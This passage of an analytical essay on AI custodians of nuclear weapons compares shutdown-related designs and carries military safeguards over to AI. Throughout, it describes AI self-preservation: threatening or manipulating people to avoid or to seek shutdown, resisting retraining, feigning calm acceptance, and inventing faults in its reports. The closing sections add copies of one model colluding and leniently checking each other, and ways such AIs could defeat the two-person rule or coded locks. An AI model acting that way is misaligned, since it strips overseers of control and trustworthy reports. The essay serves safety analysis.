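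A custodian that wanted to be destroyed could be dangerous, because the enemy's missiles would give it a reason to attack. In the earlier example of deterrence, a launch was worth 10 − 0.8*L*, where *L* was what the custodian would lose from retaliation. If destruction were worth 100 to the custodian, *L* would be −100 and a launch would be worth 10 + 80 = 90.

A shutdown-seeking custodian could also threaten people to make them switch it off. This would probably work better than a threat made to avoid shutdown, because people could comply by pressing a button. But the country would then have no custodian, and a successor built the same way would have the same reason to make the threat. If the government instead gave the custodian easy access to the button, it might shut itself down almost immediately.

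Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge some of this danger in a footnote. They say they wouldn't want the AI to conclude that the best way to get shut down was to destroy itself along with much of the population, as it might if it had a bomb. If it believed it was identical with all its copies, it might even try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survived.

There are several proposed answers to the general worry that a shutdown-seeking AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. Developers could punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, reducing the AI's computing power until it could do nothing to speed up the process, but not quite switching it off. Obeying would then be the faster route to shutdown. If an AI did manipulate people, developers would shut it down and design better obstacles for the next version. They could also use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their methods,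 then give the final system a different goal.

Learning from failures is reasonable when a failure means disturbing pictures, which is their example, but not when it could mean a nuclear launch. Their last suggestion suits custody much better. A laboratory could put the off button behind a copy of the lock that protects a real warhead and see whether the AI could switch itself off. This would test the lock without giving the AI a weapon.

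### Existential indifference

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that self-preservation is the root of misaligned behaviour, and that an AI should place no value on its own continuation. Mao models this indifference on the detachment from the future described in studies of suicidal people, but tries to separate that detachment from the suffering that causes it.

Mao defines an AI as existentially indifferent if it values its own survival only to the extent that survival serves its goal. Such an AI would still have an instrumental motive to survive, so a custodian whose goal was to keep its missiles ready would resist a successor that was going to dismantle them.

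Mao addresses the instrumental motive with an extra rule that stops the AI from treating its own existence as something its plans could change. This seems to conflict with the definition, which lets the AI act to keep itself running when that serves its goal best. The rule would also be an odd limitation in a custodian, which has to recognize that it can't transmit an order tomorrow unless it is still running. Mao concedes that even an indifferent AI might deceive people to achieve its goals.

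Mao used a program to score 600 texts by six models for signs of this attitude, and found that further training on 500 synthetic examples moved one model's scores in the expected direction. Mao didn't test whether that model then resisted shutdown less. Mao also warns that a model might feign calm acceptance while suppressing a wish to continue. Such a model would be a worse custodian than one that openly argued for its own survival.

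### Which failures would these designs prevent?

None of the five designs prevents all four failures, and most of them make at least one more likely.

| Design | Use without authority | Failure to act on a valid order | Misreporting | Refusal to give up control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | Possible, if bad luck makes it seek the button | Little changed | No reason to avoid the button by slanting reports | Obeys the button, but its subsystems may not |
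| Uncertainty about people's wishes | Less likely while it is unsure | More likely if it can't reach anyone | Less likely while it trusts people's judgement | Less likely until it becomes confident |
| POST | No threats for the sake of survival, but others remain possible | More likely in an attack | Possible if slanting costs it nothing | Allows shutdown, but may resist retraining |
| Shutdown-seeking | More likely | More likely, since it may switch itself off | It may invent faults in itself | Gives up its post gladly, but may resist losing its shutdown goal |
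| Existential indifference | Its own destruction alone won't deter it | Won't disobey just to save itself | Possible for the sake of its goal | Depends on what its successor will do |

Several of these designs are vulnerable to theft. A custodian that fully ignored its own survival wouldn't defend the computer it ran on. It could still defend the missiles if that was its goal, but thieves usually disable the guard first. The government could protect the computer with walls, alarms and soldiers, which can do the job without a wish to survive.

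Developers would also have to make the design work in a crisis unlike any the custodian had met in training. Thorstad discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that implies this would be very hard. It assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, so good behaviour in training is no evidence of how it will behave in new situations. Thorstad answers that an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. He is surely right that AI models generalise, but they do so imperfectly, and a nuclear war would be much less familiar to the custodian than an albino snake. Anthropic found that a model that had stopped blackmailing people still misbehaved in unfamiliar tests.

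### Giving the custodian a life after its post

A government could instead let the AI keep its wish to survive but make losing the post less of a threat to its survival. Human officers mostly accept being relieved of duty because they go home afterwards, while an AI custodian facing deletion would cease to exist.

In the earlier model of threats, staying in operation was worth 100 to the custodian, and a threat was worth 60 because it had a 60% chance of working. Suppose that a custodian that steps down peacefully keeps something worth 70, and one whose threat fails keeps nothing. If *p* is the chance of shutdown, doing nothing is then worth 100 − 30*p*. That is at least 70, so a threat is never better than doing nothing. But if the custodian thinks the government has only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the 70 is worth 35 to it, and a threat is better once *p* is above about 62%, which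 is still safer than the 40% threshold in the earlier model.

Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could provide something of this kind and end the prisoner's dilemma they describe between people and AIs. They don't propose a right not to be shut down. Such a right would benefit the AI only at people's expense, so the AI would doubt that people would keep honouring it as the technology improved. Even if the AI trusted them to honour it, the right would keep the peace only under narrow assumptions.

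They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. A contract never to attack would be worthless, since after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. But people and AIs could make many small trades, such as exchanging computing power for a medical discovery. Each trade would leave both sides a little better off, and an attack would end all future trade. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence.

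This argument applies better to a company's AI than to a custodian. A custodian has one job, and a government would be unlikely to let it sell its services to others. It could earn computing time to use after retirement. But an AI that can own things can also take bribes, and an enemy might offer it more than its own government does.

Yoshua Bengio opposes giving AI systems any rights. He told the *Guardian* that they already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, an essay that quotes him, replies that legal systems limit rights all the time. It argues that governments can jail people after a fair trial, so they could also switch off an AI after a transparent process with an independent review.

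Bengio's objection doesn't directly apply to Salib and Goldstein's list of rights, although an AI with the right to make contracts might well bargain for a promise to keep it running. The reply works for most AI systems but needs changing for one that controls missiles. Nobody could wait for a hearing while it prepared to launch, so the law would have to let overseers suspend it at once and hold the review afterwards. The essay suggests something similar, which is to take an AI offline temporarily to repair its values.

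A government would give up less by promising to preserve a retired model than by promising never to switch it off. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a file costs little, so this kind of promise is also easier to believe. There is some indirect evidence that it could help. The models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when they read that they would never run again, and Migliarini and colleagues found less bias in the models they tested when the successor was described as a continuation of the old system.

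But preserving an AI's weights would reassure only a custodian that cares about them, not one that wants to keep its current copy running or to keep missiles that its successor will dismantle. The stored copy would also contain a great deal of knowledge about the locks and procedures at a missile base, so the government would have to guard it for as long as that knowledge was useful. If the archive could survive a war, the threat of retaliation would deter the custodian less.

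### How armed forces manage human custodians

Armed forces don't try to remove the wish to live from the people who guard nuclear weapons. The American screening programme for nuclear posts treats suicidal behaviour as a reason to take someone off duty. A person in crisis is very different from a calmly indifferent machine, but the policy also reflects the fact that threats do little to deter someone who doesn't expect to live. Mao calls indifference to survival a necessary condition for a safe superintelligence. It isn't necessary for human custodians, at least, since nobody is known to have used a nuclear weapon without authority in the 80 years that such weapons have existed.

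The weapons are protected mostly by safeguards designed in case any one person fails. Under the two-person rule, nobody is alone with a weapon or its controls. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys together, and an immediate launch also needs a second crew in another bunker to do the same. Coded locks keep a crew from using a weapon until someone elsewhere sends the code. Staff are screened for drug use, debts and mental illness, and must report worrying changes in their colleagues. Governments also divide authority so that the people who can order a launch don't hold the weapons.

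These arrangements have sometimes depended on one person's disagreement. In October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By most accounts the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it.

### Two copies are not two people

The two-person rule works because two people are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same moment. Suppose each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of agreeing to an unauthorised launch in a given crisis. If the guards fail independently, the chance that both agree is one in a million. If they are copies of one model reading the same screen, it could be close to one in 1,000. Even if the second copy went along with the first only half the time, the chance would be one in 2,000, 500 times as high as with independent guards.

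| Safeguard | Why it works with people | With copies of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person rule | The second person probably doesn't share the first one's mistake or motive | Weak, because the copies tend to fail together |
| Coded lock | The crew doesn't have the code | As good as with people, if the AI can't get the code or control the lock |
| Screening | Past conduct and watchful colleagues reveal problems | One set of tests covers every copy, but so does one missed fault |
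| Divided authority | Different offices have different information and interests | Weak if the same model works in every office |

People sometimes fail together too. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at a Montana base had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. But those officers had to learn the habit from each other, while copies of a model start with the same habits and can also learn from each other, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

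A copy of the custodian may also be lenient when checking its reports. Migliarini and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models favour their own writing when asked to judge texts. If a custodian sent a slanted report to another copy, the second copy might accept the reasoning because it would have reasoned the same way.

Using two models from different companies should make them less likely to fail together, but it probably helps less than using two different people. The companies train their models on much of the same text, and all 16 models in Anthropic's blackmail study leaked confidential plans in some runs. A government could measure how often two models fail together by testing both on the same thousands of simulated crises. It can't test two officers that way, which is one advantage of machine custodians.

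A person makes a better second guard for an AI than another AI does, if the person has a separate source of information. An officer who sees only the AI's screen will mostly share its mistakes. The officer would need a telephone line to the radar station, like the one American officers used in 1979, and enough practice to doubt the AI.

Coded locks carry over best because a custodian that can't fire without a code from outside can't credibly threaten to fire, whether it wants to survive, wants to be switched off or has no preference. It could still try to trick someone into sending the code, so whoever holds the code shouldn't rely on the custodian for news of an attack. An old drawback also remains, which is that the code may not arrive after a surprise attack. A government could avoid this by giving the AI the code in advance, but it would lose most of the lock's protection.
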